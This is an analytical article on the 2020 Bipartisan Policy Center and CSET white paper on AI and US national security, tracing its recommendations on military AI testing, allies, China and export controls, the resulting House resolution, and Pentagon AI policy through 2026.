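# Artificial Intelligence and National Security: the 2020 white paper by the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET with Robin Kelly and Will Hurd

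## Who wrote the paper, why, and what it asked for

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* is a white paper released on 30 July 2020 by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank in Washington, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They wrote it in consultation with two members of the US House of Representatives, Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, and Will Hurd, a Republican from Texas. The paper is about 14 pages long and sets out five principles and 25 recommendations on the use of artificial intelligence by the US military and intelligence agencies, relations with China and Russia, the testing of AI systems, and controls on the export of advanced computer chips.

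The Defense Department had already adopted an AI strategy in 2018, and its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) coordinated AI projects across the armed services. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) the same year, as a temporary advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The commission planned to publish its final report in March 2021 (NSCAI, 2020). Much of the new interest in AI came from machine learning, a way of building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET wanted the United States to adopt the technology for defence. They also feared that competition with China and Russia would push governments to field systems that nobody had tested or understood well, causing accidents and unintended escalation.

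### From the 2018 hearings to four white papers

Hurd and Kelly had worked on AI together before either institute became involved. Hurd chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, and Kelly was its ranking member, the senior member from the other party. The subcommittee began hearings on AI in February 2018, and that September the two published their findings in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They called AI an immature technology and recommended above all that the federal government spend more on research and development. Witnesses from the chip companies Nvidia and Intel had told them that American research funding was flat or falling behind that of other countries.

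National security was a side issue at that stage. The official summary, the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists four areas of concern: the workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use. Hurd and Kelly discussed military AI in a passage on American leadership. They worried that Russia or China might overtake the United States, gain an edge in cybersecurity and build autonomous weapons with little regard for humanitarian law. They concluded that the country could not keep its lead "absent political leadership from Congress and the Executive Branch". The House repeated that sentence in its resolution two years later.

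Hurd and Kelly's partnership with the Bipartisan Policy Center followed on 24 October 2019. Eversden (2019) reported in *Legislators want to know how the government should approach AI* that the two lawmakers and the think tank would spend the coming months consulting experts, companies and consumer advocates, and then produce a national AI strategy to guide Congress and the executive branch. Hurd gave a reason he repeated in almost every later statement: "If America loses its advantage in technology, it will have a devastating effect". Kelly said that "we are woefully underprepared for this technological revolution".

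Hurd and Kelly had overlapping but not identical motives. At a public discussion on 25 August 2020, transcribed in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020), Hurd spoke of a struggle with the Chinese Communist Party and of keeping English and the dollar dominant. Kelly said she agreed to join when Hurd called because AI was already affecting the world. She admitted that the subject had not been high on her list before she joined the subcommittee, and she contrasted Hurd's view from 30,000 feet with her own from 2,000, that of "the everyday person". Much of what she said concerned jobs, rural broadband and the diversity of technology companies. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's release for the national security paper, *New Report Calls for Prioritizing National Security in AI Development*, she addressed both staying on the cutting edge and the ethical use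 of AI by the armed services. Hurd, a former undercover CIA officer, argued in the same release that the country could not stand aside while its adversaries invested.

Jason Grumet, the think tank's president, told the August audience that the project had held about half a dozen meetings and heard from more than 80 organisations and individuals. The project produced four white papers. The first, on the workforce, appeared on 23 July 2020, and Hurd said it came first because AI would affect every industry. The national security paper followed a week later. The third paper, on research and development, was written with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The fourth, on ethics, was released on the day of the discussion.

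### Authors, lawmakers and funders

Press coverage tended to credit the lawmakers. Wired's *What's This?* reported that Hurd and Kelly "offered suggestions" for keeping ahead of China, and the engineering society ASME described the research paper as a report that the two representatives had released. The authorship line of the national security paper is more exact, crediting the work to the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET "in consultation with" Kelly and Hurd. In its *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers*, the Bipartisan Policy Center thanks both for their guidance "throughout the entire drafting process", and at the August event Hurd spoke of "our white paper". The two institutes probably are best described as the paper's writers, with Kelly and Hurd helping to shape it and being willing to defend it in public.

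The acknowledgements cover all four papers together, so they don't show who drafted which. They list nine people from CSET: Carrick Flynn, Danny Hague, Andrew Imbrie, Saif Khan, Rita Konaev, Jason Matheny, Igor Mikolic-Torreira, Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot. The role of Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, is the clearest, because the moderator of the August panel introduced her as someone who had helped draft the national security paper.

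The Bipartisan Policy Center also lists many outsiders who informed the series or commented on it. They include officials from the JAIC and the Energy Department, staff of Google, IBM and Nvidia, a RAND researcher, and people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The Center adds that their inclusion "does not indicate an endorsement of the papers' findings", so being listed does not mean that they supported the 25 recommendations.

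Nine companies paid for the series: Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. Employees of all but Cotiviti and KPMG were among the people consulted, and a Workday executive moderated the expert panel in August. Amazon and Palantir sold computing services or software to American defence and intelligence agencies, so they had a stake in how quickly those agencies adopted AI. The acknowledgements don't list the amounts given or link any recommendation to a donor. The paper advised keeping machine learning out of high-stakes military uses for the time being, which does not seem intended to promote sales.

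### Five principles and 25 recommendations

The five principles run as follows, slightly shortened:

1. Defence and intelligence agencies should build and field AI with a focus on human-machine teaming (people and AI systems share a task while people keep responsibility), on trustworthiness, and on the ethical principles for AI that the Defense Department had adopted in February 2020.
2. The United States should work closely with allies and cooperate "selectively and pragmatically" with competitors such as Russia and China.
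3. The government should develop better measures of other countries' AI sectors. These should cover both capabilities, such as funding, patents and chip plants, and the conditions that make progress possible, such as talent and usable data.
4. The government should invest in research, testing and standards so that AI systems become more trustworthy.
5. Controls on exports and investment should be narrow in aim and strict in enforcement, to keep sensitive AI technology from reaching China.

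The recommendations follow this order but are spread unevenly. The table shows how they divide by subject and by the body asked to act. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department.

| Subject | Recommendations | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence use, trust, ethics | 1–8 | Defense Department, including the JAIC and the services' AI offices (1–7); military lawyers (8) |
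| Allies and competitors | 9–17 | State Department (10, 16, 17); Defense Department (12, 13, 15); Congress and the White House (13, 14, 15); intelligence agencies (12); NIST (10); National Science Foundation (11); "the United States" (9) |
| Measuring and supporting AI strength | 18–20 | Intelligence agencies (18); the federal government in general (19, 20) |
| Research, testing, standards | 21–23 | Defense and intelligence agencies (21); NIST (22); National Science Foundation and Energy Department (23) |
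| Export controls | 24–25 | State and Commerce Departments |

Of the paper's 25 recommendations, 17 cover military use or foreign relations. Only two cover export controls, although they are among the most specific in the paper. Investment controls appear in the fifth principle but in none of the recommendations.

The recommendations' addressees don't fit well with the purpose that the Bipartisan Policy Center gave in the introduction, "to provide the legislative branch with potential actions it can take". Seventeen of the 25 recommendations go wholly or partly to the Defense, State or Commerce Departments, if NIST counts as part of Commerce. Congress is an addressee of three, numbers 13, 14 and 15, always alongside the White House or one of its offices. By contrast, most of the proposals in the workforce paper, which also has 25 recommendations, went to particular congressional committees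 and federal agencies, according to National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020).

Congress can act on recommendations that don't name it, because it can order a department to write a report and decides how much money an agency has to spend. Recommendations 22 and 23, for example, don't mention Congress but ask for funds for research on testing, which only Congress can appropriate. Toner evidently understood the paper this way, since she said of the recommendations at its release that "it's up to Congress to act on them". Still, a congressional aide drafting a bill from the paper would have had to work out which committee should do what for most of the recommendations.

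In the version on the think tank's website, recommendation 15 repeats recommendation 13 word for word. Both ask Congress, the White House and the Secretary of Defense to adopt the National Security Commission's proposals from the first quarter of 2020 on cooperation with allies, beginning with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The sentence introducing recommendation 15, however, is about engaging Russia and China on AI safety, so the repetition looks like an editing mistake that may have displaced a recommendation on that subject. The web version therefore has 24 distinct recommendations. The words "June 2020" also appear in the middle of a sentence in the introduction. They are most likely left over from a page header, which would suggest that the text was largely finished a month before its release.

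The agreement between the commission and the think tank is weaker support for their conclusions than two independent inquiries would have given, because the paper borrowed from the commission and the two groups shared members and sources. Schmidt told the August audience that the commission's recommendations were very similar to the think tank's. He also pointed out that two of his commissioners, Jason Matheny and Robert Work, were associated with CSET and the Center for a New American Security, which had helped to write two of the four papers. He said the agreement showed either "common wisdom or common delusion", and complained that too few people were taking part in the conversation.

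### From white paper to House resolution

The four papers were meant to lead to a statement by Congress. Hurd and Kelly introduced one on 16 September 2020 as House Concurrent Resolution 116. It grouped 78 actions under the themes of the four papers, according to FedScoop's *Hurd, Kelly make final push to create a national AI strategy*. A concurrent resolution needs the agreement of both the House and the Senate. This one had 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* (2020). It went to six House committees but did not advance beyond them.

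On 4 December, with the session nearly over and his retirement from Congress approaching, Hurd introduced House Resolution 1250, a version that needed only the House's approval. Four days later Paul Tonko, a Democrat from New York, asked the House to take it from the same six committees and consider it immediately. Nobody objected, and the House adopted it without a recorded vote (Congressional Record, 2020). The outcome was evidently not in doubt, because Kelly had risen around midday "to celebrate passage" before the House adopted the resolution. Its adoption shows that no member present chose to block it, but is weak evidence of how many had read it or would have voted for money to carry it out. The six committees did not include Armed Services or Intelligence, which oversee most of the bodies to which the white paper was addressed.

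The resolution's own five guiding principles are global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research and development, and ethics. The white paper's material is in the fourth section, on national security, which keeps a version of each of the paper's five principles, often in looser words.

The resolution expresses "the sense of the House of Representatives", meaning that it records the opinion of one chamber. It does not go to the Senate or the president, change any law, provide money or require any department to act. It lists principles that should guide a national AI strategy and leaves the strategy itself to others, so Hurd overstated it when he described it on the House floor as a resolution "to create a national artificial intelligence strategy". The concurrent version would have carried more political weight because the Senate would also have adopted it, but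 it would not have been law either.

Hurd had chosen a resolution because AI falls under many House committees, and a bill on the whole subject would have had to get through all of them. He said in August that a resolution could state a direction first, and individual recommendations could then become separate bills. His model was the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to propose a strategy for cyber defence. In September, according to FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020), he spoke of turning "80-plus recommendations" from the four papers into bills as narrow as possible, because narrow bills pass more easily. He also hoped that Congress would grade agencies on AI with a public scorecard, as it already did for their purchases of information technology. Joe Biden was to take office in January, and in a statement quoted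 by FedScoop reporter Nyczepir, Kelly said she was glad that the House could "signal to the next administration this body's AI priorities".

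## Military use of AI: where to adopt it and how to test it

Eleven of the 25 recommendations, numbers 1 to 8 and 21 to 23, concern how the US armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI and check that it works. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET wanted the Pentagon to move quickly in some areas and hold back in others. They set the boundary in recommendation 21, under which agencies should use machine learning only where a failure would not endanger anyone, such as in office systems, "until much higher standards of reliability, interpretability, and security can be achieved".

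### Why machine learning was to wait

The argument begins with the brittleness and opacity of machine learning. A system that does well on familiar inputs can malfunction in unexpected ways on unfamiliar ones. Even experts also have great difficulty working out why a system gave a particular answer, because its behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data. The two institutes considered deep learning, which was behind most of the recent progress, the most brittle and opaque kind of machine learning.

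These properties create two dangers in war. An adversary can search for inputs that cause errors and exploit them, for instance by painting a vehicle so that image-recognition software misidentifies it. Even without interference, a system used in battle will eventually encounter a situation that its training data did not cover.

The military would normally look for such faults through testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that a system passes before it enters service. The Pentagon's established methods rely on exhaustive evaluation in advance, which is not feasible for machine learning. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Engineers could not try every input to older software either, but they could work out which cases to test by reading its rules, which a learned system does not have.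 According to the two institutes, developers were relying on their own informal tests. The institutes pointed instead to an approach from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which developers keep verifying a system as they change it. They expected friendly fire, unintended attacks and sabotage if testing methods did not improve.

The premises were sound for the systems of 2020. The conclusion is harder to apply because the paper sets no error rate or test for "much higher standards" and names no official to judge whether a system has passed. An agency could declare the condition met at any time, and a congressional committee would have no agreed measure for challenging it.

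### Three classes of military AI

The two institutes took their categories from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf 2020) reports on a study that RAND carried out for the JAIC after Congress asked for one. The RAND team held 102 interviews with officials, companies and academics, then placed military uses of AI on a spectrum according to four factors: how far the user controls the surroundings, how much data, computing power and bandwidth are available, how fast the system must respond, and how much harm a failure would do. A later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues 2021), estimates when investments made in 2019 would lead to widespread use. The table sorts three of the white paper's examples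 accordingly.

| Class | Typical conditions | Example | Widespread use expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample data, hours or days to answer, recoverable failures | Predictive maintenance | Within 5 years |
| Mission support AI | Between the other two | Project Maven's analysis of drone video | In 5 to 10 years for most uses |
| Operational AI | Hostile setting, scarce data and bandwidth, answers in real time, grave failures | Autonomous weapons | After more than 10 years for most uses |

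Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. The white paper treats this as enterprise AI, and its recommendation 1 is for the Pentagon to prioritize such uses in logistics and sustainment. But Tarraf put AI for logistics planning under mission support and warned that the boundaries of all three classes are unclear. Predictive maintenance can also affect safety, because an aircraft could crash if mechanics skip an inspection after the software wrongly predicts that an engine part will last. Using the software's forecasts to add inspections is much safer than using them to replace inspections.

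RAND's examples of operational AI include the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, whose rules engineers wrote long before deep learning became practical. Recommendation 21 covers only machine learning, so it would not have applied to these older automated defences. For self-steering vehicles and machines, the white paper recommends only a report on realistic timelines from demonstration to widespread use (recommendation 3).

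The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET used RAND's three classes of AI to support the limit in recommendation 21, but RAND's own advice was less strict. RAND's team expected operational AI to take longer, but advised the Pentagon to pursue all three classes, with special attention to testing in mission support and operational uses. It also thought some operational uses could and should advance faster than the general estimate.

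Recommendation 2, that the JAIC and the armed services' AI offices produce strategic plans on enterprise AI, resembles two of RAND's proposals but omits the baselines and measures of progress that RAND wanted in those plans.

### Project Maven and the human check

Project Maven is the hardest use to reconcile with the limit. The Pentagon used it to identify objects and activity in drone video, and the Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET credited it with demonstrating the value of machine learning in the campaign against Islamic State. Yet they also called current systems unsuited to operational uses and to "many" mission support uses, and RAND classed Maven as mission support. "Many" allows for exceptions, but they did not explain why Maven was one. Maven also does not fit easily within recommendation 21, because identifying hostile activity during a bombing campaign is hard to describe as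 non-safety-critical when it may help the military decide whom to attack.

The best defence of Maven is that a human analyst looks at the same video and can reject what the software has flagged. Hurd gave another reason at the August 2020 discussion, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's transcript. A former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had estimated that watching all of its moving video would take 2 million analysts. Without software, nobody would see most of the footage, so analysts are usually no worse off when the software misses a vehicle. False alarms are more dangerous, since they can direct weapons at people whom the military would otherwise have ignored. The white paper does not report how often Maven raised false alarms or compare its performance with that of unaided analysts. Its praise for the project is therefore weak evidence that machine learning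 was ready for this work.

Human review is useful only if the analyst has the time and information to disagree. At the same event, Eric Schmidt said he fully supported the American doctrine of keeping a human in the loop, but he doubted that an operator under attack would stop to debate the accuracy of an AI system that advised pressing a button. He added that the military plans its decisions around human reaction times, and AI can act faster.

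His example shows why the white paper should have kept RAND's factor of speed. The paper sorts the three classes only by the harm a failure would cause and by how uncontrolled the setting is. An analyst with an hour can compare the software's finding with other intelligence, but an operator with five seconds can do little more than accept or refuse it. A rule about how much time and independent information the reviewer must have would probably separate safe from unsafe uses better than RAND's classes do.

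### Trust, ethics and courts-martial

Recommendation 6 is to research how people trust machines under stress and how to train them to trust a system to the right degree. The two institutes noted that some researchers had found that people trust machines too little in risky situations, while others had found that they trust them too much. Helen Toner of CSET separated two problems in August: operators need to know when to rely on a system, and developers need to build systems that deserve that trust. Recommendation 7, that the Pentagon emphasize safety and robustness in its research on human-machine teaming, addresses the second problem. Training alone cannot meet Schmidt's objection, because operators can learn when to doubt a system only if testers have found out where it fails.

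The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI came from its Defense Innovation Board. AI should be:

- responsible, with people exercising judgement and answering for the results;
- equitable, with efforts to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable, so that staff can understand and audit how developers built it;
- reliable, with tests for clearly defined uses;
- governable, so that people can switch it off when it misbehaves.

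The principles apply in and out of combat. Recommendation 4 is to create guidelines for applying them throughout a system's life. Recommendation 5 is that the Pentagon weigh the costs and benefits of explaining its approach to humanitarian and civil society groups as well as to industry and universities.

In Recommendation 8, the white paper calls for military lawyers to develop guidelines on how courts-martial should handle accountability for autonomous systems, but it proposes none itself. A court-martial tries individual members of the armed forces, and serious charges generally require proof of intent or some degree of negligence. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody foresaw, the operator may have followed instructions, the commander may have relied on test results, and the programmer may be a civilian whom the court cannot try. The Pentagon's principles keep people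 responsible but don't specify who should answer for such deaths.

### A leading role for NIST

The two institutes recommended funding agencies outside the Pentagon to work on testing. Recommendation 22 would give NIST the money to lead the federal government's work on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for machine learning. The institutes argued that a body like NIST could draw on expertise in universities and companies. Recommendation 23 would fund basic research on TEVV through the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

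RAND had recommended that the JAIC lead on testing, together with the Pentagon's own testing and acquisition offices, and that every AI project include money for tests. NIST knows how to write measurement standards that industry will use, but it does not decide whether a missile enters service, and much of the data on how weapons perform is secret. A NIST standard would affect weapons only if the Pentagon required its programmes to meet it, and recommendation 22 does not require this.

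### What the House kept

The U.S. House of Representatives kept much of this material in *H. Res. 1250*, which it adopted in December 2020. Under the resolution, national security agencies should work with outside experts on best practices for TEVV, invest in the trustworthiness of human-machine teams, and engage experts on ethical guidelines. The House also found that effective testing of AI would require "new paradigms". The resolution's section on national security does not mention NIST or courts-martial.

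The House's version of recommendation 21 is looser. The white paper recommended that agencies "focus the development and deployment" of machine learning on non-safety-critical settings, while the House asked them to "prioritize the development" of AI for "non-critical tasks". The House also changed "much higher" standards to "suitable" ones, and replaced "interpretability" with "interoperability" in the phrase "reliability, interpretability, and security".

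Interpretability is how well people can understand why a system produced a result, while interoperability is the ability of systems to work together, for example when American and British forces exchange data. An opaque system could meet all three of the House's standards, even though opacity was one of the two reasons for the limit.

### Testing and oversight since 2020

NIST received a mandate, but it cannot be credited to the white paper, because the House had already passed a defence bill calling on NIST to set up a framework. The bill passed on 21 July 2020, nine days before the paper's release, and Chandler Morse, who moderated the panel that August, mentioned the provision. The final act, which became law in January 2021, required NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to write a voluntary framework for managing their risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023.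 Later that year the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced models, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST gained a substantial role in testing commercial AI, but the Pentagon still decides whether a weapon is ready.

In 2022, the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office reported to the deputy secretary of defence until 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the department's research and engineering chief. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), some analysts warned that the change could bury AI work inside the organisation. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, replied that it allowed his staff to move faster.

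Toner told Wired in 2020 that the Pentagon was trying to build reliable and responsible systems, but that it might lack "the ability or institutional support". An audit published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, largely supports her doubt. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Its working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because staff were busy with other tasks, such as guidance on generative AI.

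GAO also surveyed officials from 10 projects, including tools that identify targets automatically or process surveillance data. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, a set of six guidelines from 2021, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how safe military AI is in general. The staffing figures are firmer evidence because they cover the whole division.

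### Speed as policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the current direction in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists seven leading projects, all to start at once, with three for warfighting, two for intelligence and two for enterprise work. One is to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

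Hegseth also changed the conditions for testing and buying AI. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The latest commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", which rules out narrower limits set by the supplier. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney points to binding provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which the board cannot waive. Both armed services committees had included rules on AI governance and model assessment in their versions of the bill, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

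The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many new ones. It does not ban autonomous weapons or confine machine learning to non-critical work. Tan (2026) noted in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the meaning of the directive's terms is still in dispute. Hegseth has reorganised the department to field more autonomous weapons. He ordered a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*. In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and on 2 December Vincent (2026) reported a first set of deadlines for it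 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Language models spread first through office work. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has offered them to all the armed services on its GenAI.mil platform, beginning with Google's Gemini. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, on having a model draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. In October the Pentagon announced a trial of AI for managing classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The white paper encouraged enterprise uses like these, but RAND had called enterprise AI "low-hanging fruit" before the paper appeared, so their growth is not evidence that the Pentagon was following the paper.

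### Whether the Pentagon followed the limit

Enterprise AI advanced as the white paper recommended, but the Pentagon pursued mission support and operational AI at the same time. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking the results. Maven's software was part of that work. The tools in GAO's survey include automatic target identification, and Hegseth's strategy does not require AI to meet a set standard of reliability or interpretability before deployment.

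There is a good case for having done so. The two institutes warned that China and Russia were eager to field AI-enabled weapons, and an American limit would not bind either country. In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advised the US military to look for uses of AI that help it exploit mass and deception and withstand cyberattacks, none of which is back-office work. AI models have also become far more capable since 2020, so a limit based on the failings of that year's systems needed revision. And forces that use a system in exercises discover faults that laboratory tests would not show. Hegseth's plan for constant experiments in the field, with feedback within days, partly resembles the continuous verification that the white paper favoured.

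These points are a strong argument against keeping machine learning in the back office until it meets some undefined standard, but a much weaker one for treating tests as an obstacle. A more capable model is not necessarily interpretable or hard to deceive, and deploying a model to every unit within 30 days would also spread any hidden fault to all of them. Replacing models that often means more testing, and so more people to do it. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address its shortage of responsible AI staff, but NPR reported that it had not acted on it by 22 October.

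## Rivalry with China: measurement, talent, allies and crisis talks

Recommendations 9 to 20 cover how the United States should work with its allies, talk to its rivals and judge how strong each country is in AI. The Bipartisan Policy Center and CSET complained that officials too often left the terms of the competition "under-specified". They thought it was easy to announce a strategy of competition but much harder to say what the powers are competing for, with what tools and over what period. Tim Hwang, then a researcher at CSET, made a similar point to National Journal that July. He felt that much of the debate in Washington amounted to calls for more money and "bigger AI", without specifying which advances would keep the country ahead.

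The two institutes proposed better metrics but did not answer their own question. Metrics can show who leads in something, but not what goal the lead should serve. If the goal is to deter an attack on Taiwan within five years, analysts should look mainly at AI in weapons that forces already have. Universities and skilled immigrants probably matter more if the goal is economic leadership in 2040.

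Bauschard (2026) made the same complaint in September 2026 in *The Race to What?*, a reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He asked what it means to lead in AI (in which capabilities, by how much and for how long) and how a small advantage in the best models would turn into military domination. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* tries to answer part of this with a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power through artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work.

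### Two ways to measure a country's strength

The white paper distinguishes capabilities-based assessments, which count outputs and assets, from conditions-based assessments, which cover whatever makes further progress possible.

| Subject | Capabilities-based | Conditions-based |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Funding, publications, patents | Partnerships between government and business, openness to foreign research networks |
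| People | Participation in leading AI conferences | Pool of talent, teaching staff, quality of education |
| Data | Not among the listed indicators | Labelled and accessible data, sharing between institutions, privacy rules |
| Computing | Chip plants and chip-making equipment | Access to international supply chains, cloud computing and test ranges for publicly funded research |

Capabilities-based and conditions-based assessments can disagree, as an invented example shows. Country A has plants that make 1 million AI chips a year, but it depends on one foreign company to service the machines. Country B has no plants and buys 900,000 chips a year, in equal shares, from three allied countries. A capabilities-based assessment puts A ahead. If the foreign company stopped servicing A's machines and output fell by 60 per cent, A would have 400,000 chips a year, whereas B would still have 600,000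 after losing one of its suppliers. An analyst who gave most weight to secure supply would therefore have ranked B higher from the start. But if an enemy navy closed B's ports, B would get nothing while A's plants kept running. The conditions-based ranking depends on which disruption the analyst expects, so it also depends on the question about goals that the two institutions left open.

Recommendation 18 is that the intelligence agencies adopt and refine both kinds of metric. The white paper does not specify how to weight the indicators or what an agency should do when the two assessments conflict. A formula is unlikely to settle these questions. In *National Power After AI*, CSET researchers Daniels and Chang (2021) argued that there is no useful universal measure of national power, because power depends on the particular contest. Japan in 1938 had about half the population of the United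 States and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one.

The indicators worth measuring also change as technology does. According to Daniels and Chang, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, so an index from 2010 would have given computing far too little weight. They also stressed how well an organisation can adapt to AI, for example by keeping its data clean and managing the risk of accidents. The white paper says analysts should study how countries integrate AI into existing systems, but its indicators don't measure how well an army does this, so a country could score highly on all of them and still field very little AI.

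The U.S. House of Representatives kept both approaches in its December 2020 resolution, but said only that national security agencies "should consider" them. The white paper had recommended that the intelligence agencies adopt them.

### The analysis centre and public computing

Recommendation 20 is for a national science and technology analysis centre to collect technical information, support decisions and circulate its findings. The recommendation is one sentence long and does not specify a budget, a parent agency or whether the centre would handle secret material. In September 2020, CSET researchers described such a centre more fully and proposed that it work from open sources. There is a good case for this, since Chinese scientists publish much of their work and the main obstacles to using it are language and volume.

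Congress does not appear to have created the centre, and the House left it out of the resolution's section on national security. Three senators introduced a bill in 2023 to create a similar body, an Office of Global Competition Analysis, but it did not pass. Existing agencies have taken on parts of the job. The CIA set up a mission centre for technology in 2021, and in 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Testing models gives better evidence of their abilities than counting patents does, but it shows little about how widely a country's army or industry uses them.

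More came of recommendation 19, which includes making computing resources available for research. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had already proposed a task force to design a National AI Research Resource within 180 days, and $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot that would give researchers cloud computing and government data. Congress ordered the task force in the defence act of January 2021, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot three years later. The commission deserves more of the credit than the white paper, which endorsed the general idea but offered no plan.

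### Talent

The white paper treats talent as one of the conditions to measure but says little about how to get more of it, and none of its 25 recommendations mentions visas. Recommendation 11 would have the National Science Foundation set up research teams with its counterparts in allied countries, partly to develop talent. Recommendation 14 includes international prize competitions, as well as grants and loans for staff exchanges between countries, especially for work on AI safety and modelling disease outbreaks.

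The companion paper, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and the Workforce*, shows why that omission matters. People born abroad made up over half of US AI workers and about two-thirds of US graduate students in AI-related fields. The share of Indian and Chinese graduates who stay in the country falls by several percentage points for each extra year they must wait for permanent residence (a green card). The think tank concluded that Washington needed a bipartisan approach to recruiting both foreign and domestic talent, with controls to protect security.

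Yet none of that paper's 25 recommendations is about immigration either. They concern Americans' education and training: more money for technology courses, wider use of Pell Grants (federal aid for students with low incomes) to pay for job training, and lifelong learning savings accounts that employers would pay into. Two address the shortage of university AI teachers, which the paper links to companies hiring new computer science PhDs. Others ask agencies to stop ruling out skilled applicants who lack conventional qualifications.

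At the August 2020 event, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's transcript, Hurd's answer to Chinese theft of technology was "We're gonna steal your engineers", and he said that their parents could come too if necessary. Eric Schmidt also wanted the best foreign researchers in the United States rather than in competitor countries. Kelly was more concerned with how the government could hire people, given what companies pay, and she liked Hurd's idea of borrowing private-sector staff for a couple of years.

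The House resolution has the same gap. In the workforce section, the House found that the country "will need to be able to attract" the best AI researchers from around the world, but the principles that follow cover education, diversity, training and federal hiring, not visas. Immigration was probably the most divisive subject the project touched, and a resolution that had to pass without objection was a poor place to settle it. But Hurd and Kelly therefore left out the measure that would have affected the supply of researchers soonest, since a reformed school curriculum takes a decade or more to produce a researcher.

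President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

### What allies were to share

The white paper proposes extensive cooperation with allies. The United States would discuss norms with them at the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and include NATO and EU members, Japan, Australia and South Korea in its work on standards. Under Recommendation 12, which goes furthest, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would plan and rehearse the use of AI with allied forces, pool money for cloud computing, and set up centres for sharing non-sensitive data and common testing standards.

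Common standards matter because allied forces increasingly exchange the outputs of software. If a British drone reports a vehicle as a tank with a confidence of 0.8, an American commander needs to know whether the software is right in 80 of 100 such cases or only ranked "tank" above other guesses. Without a shared test, allies can misinterpret each other's results even when their systems are connected.

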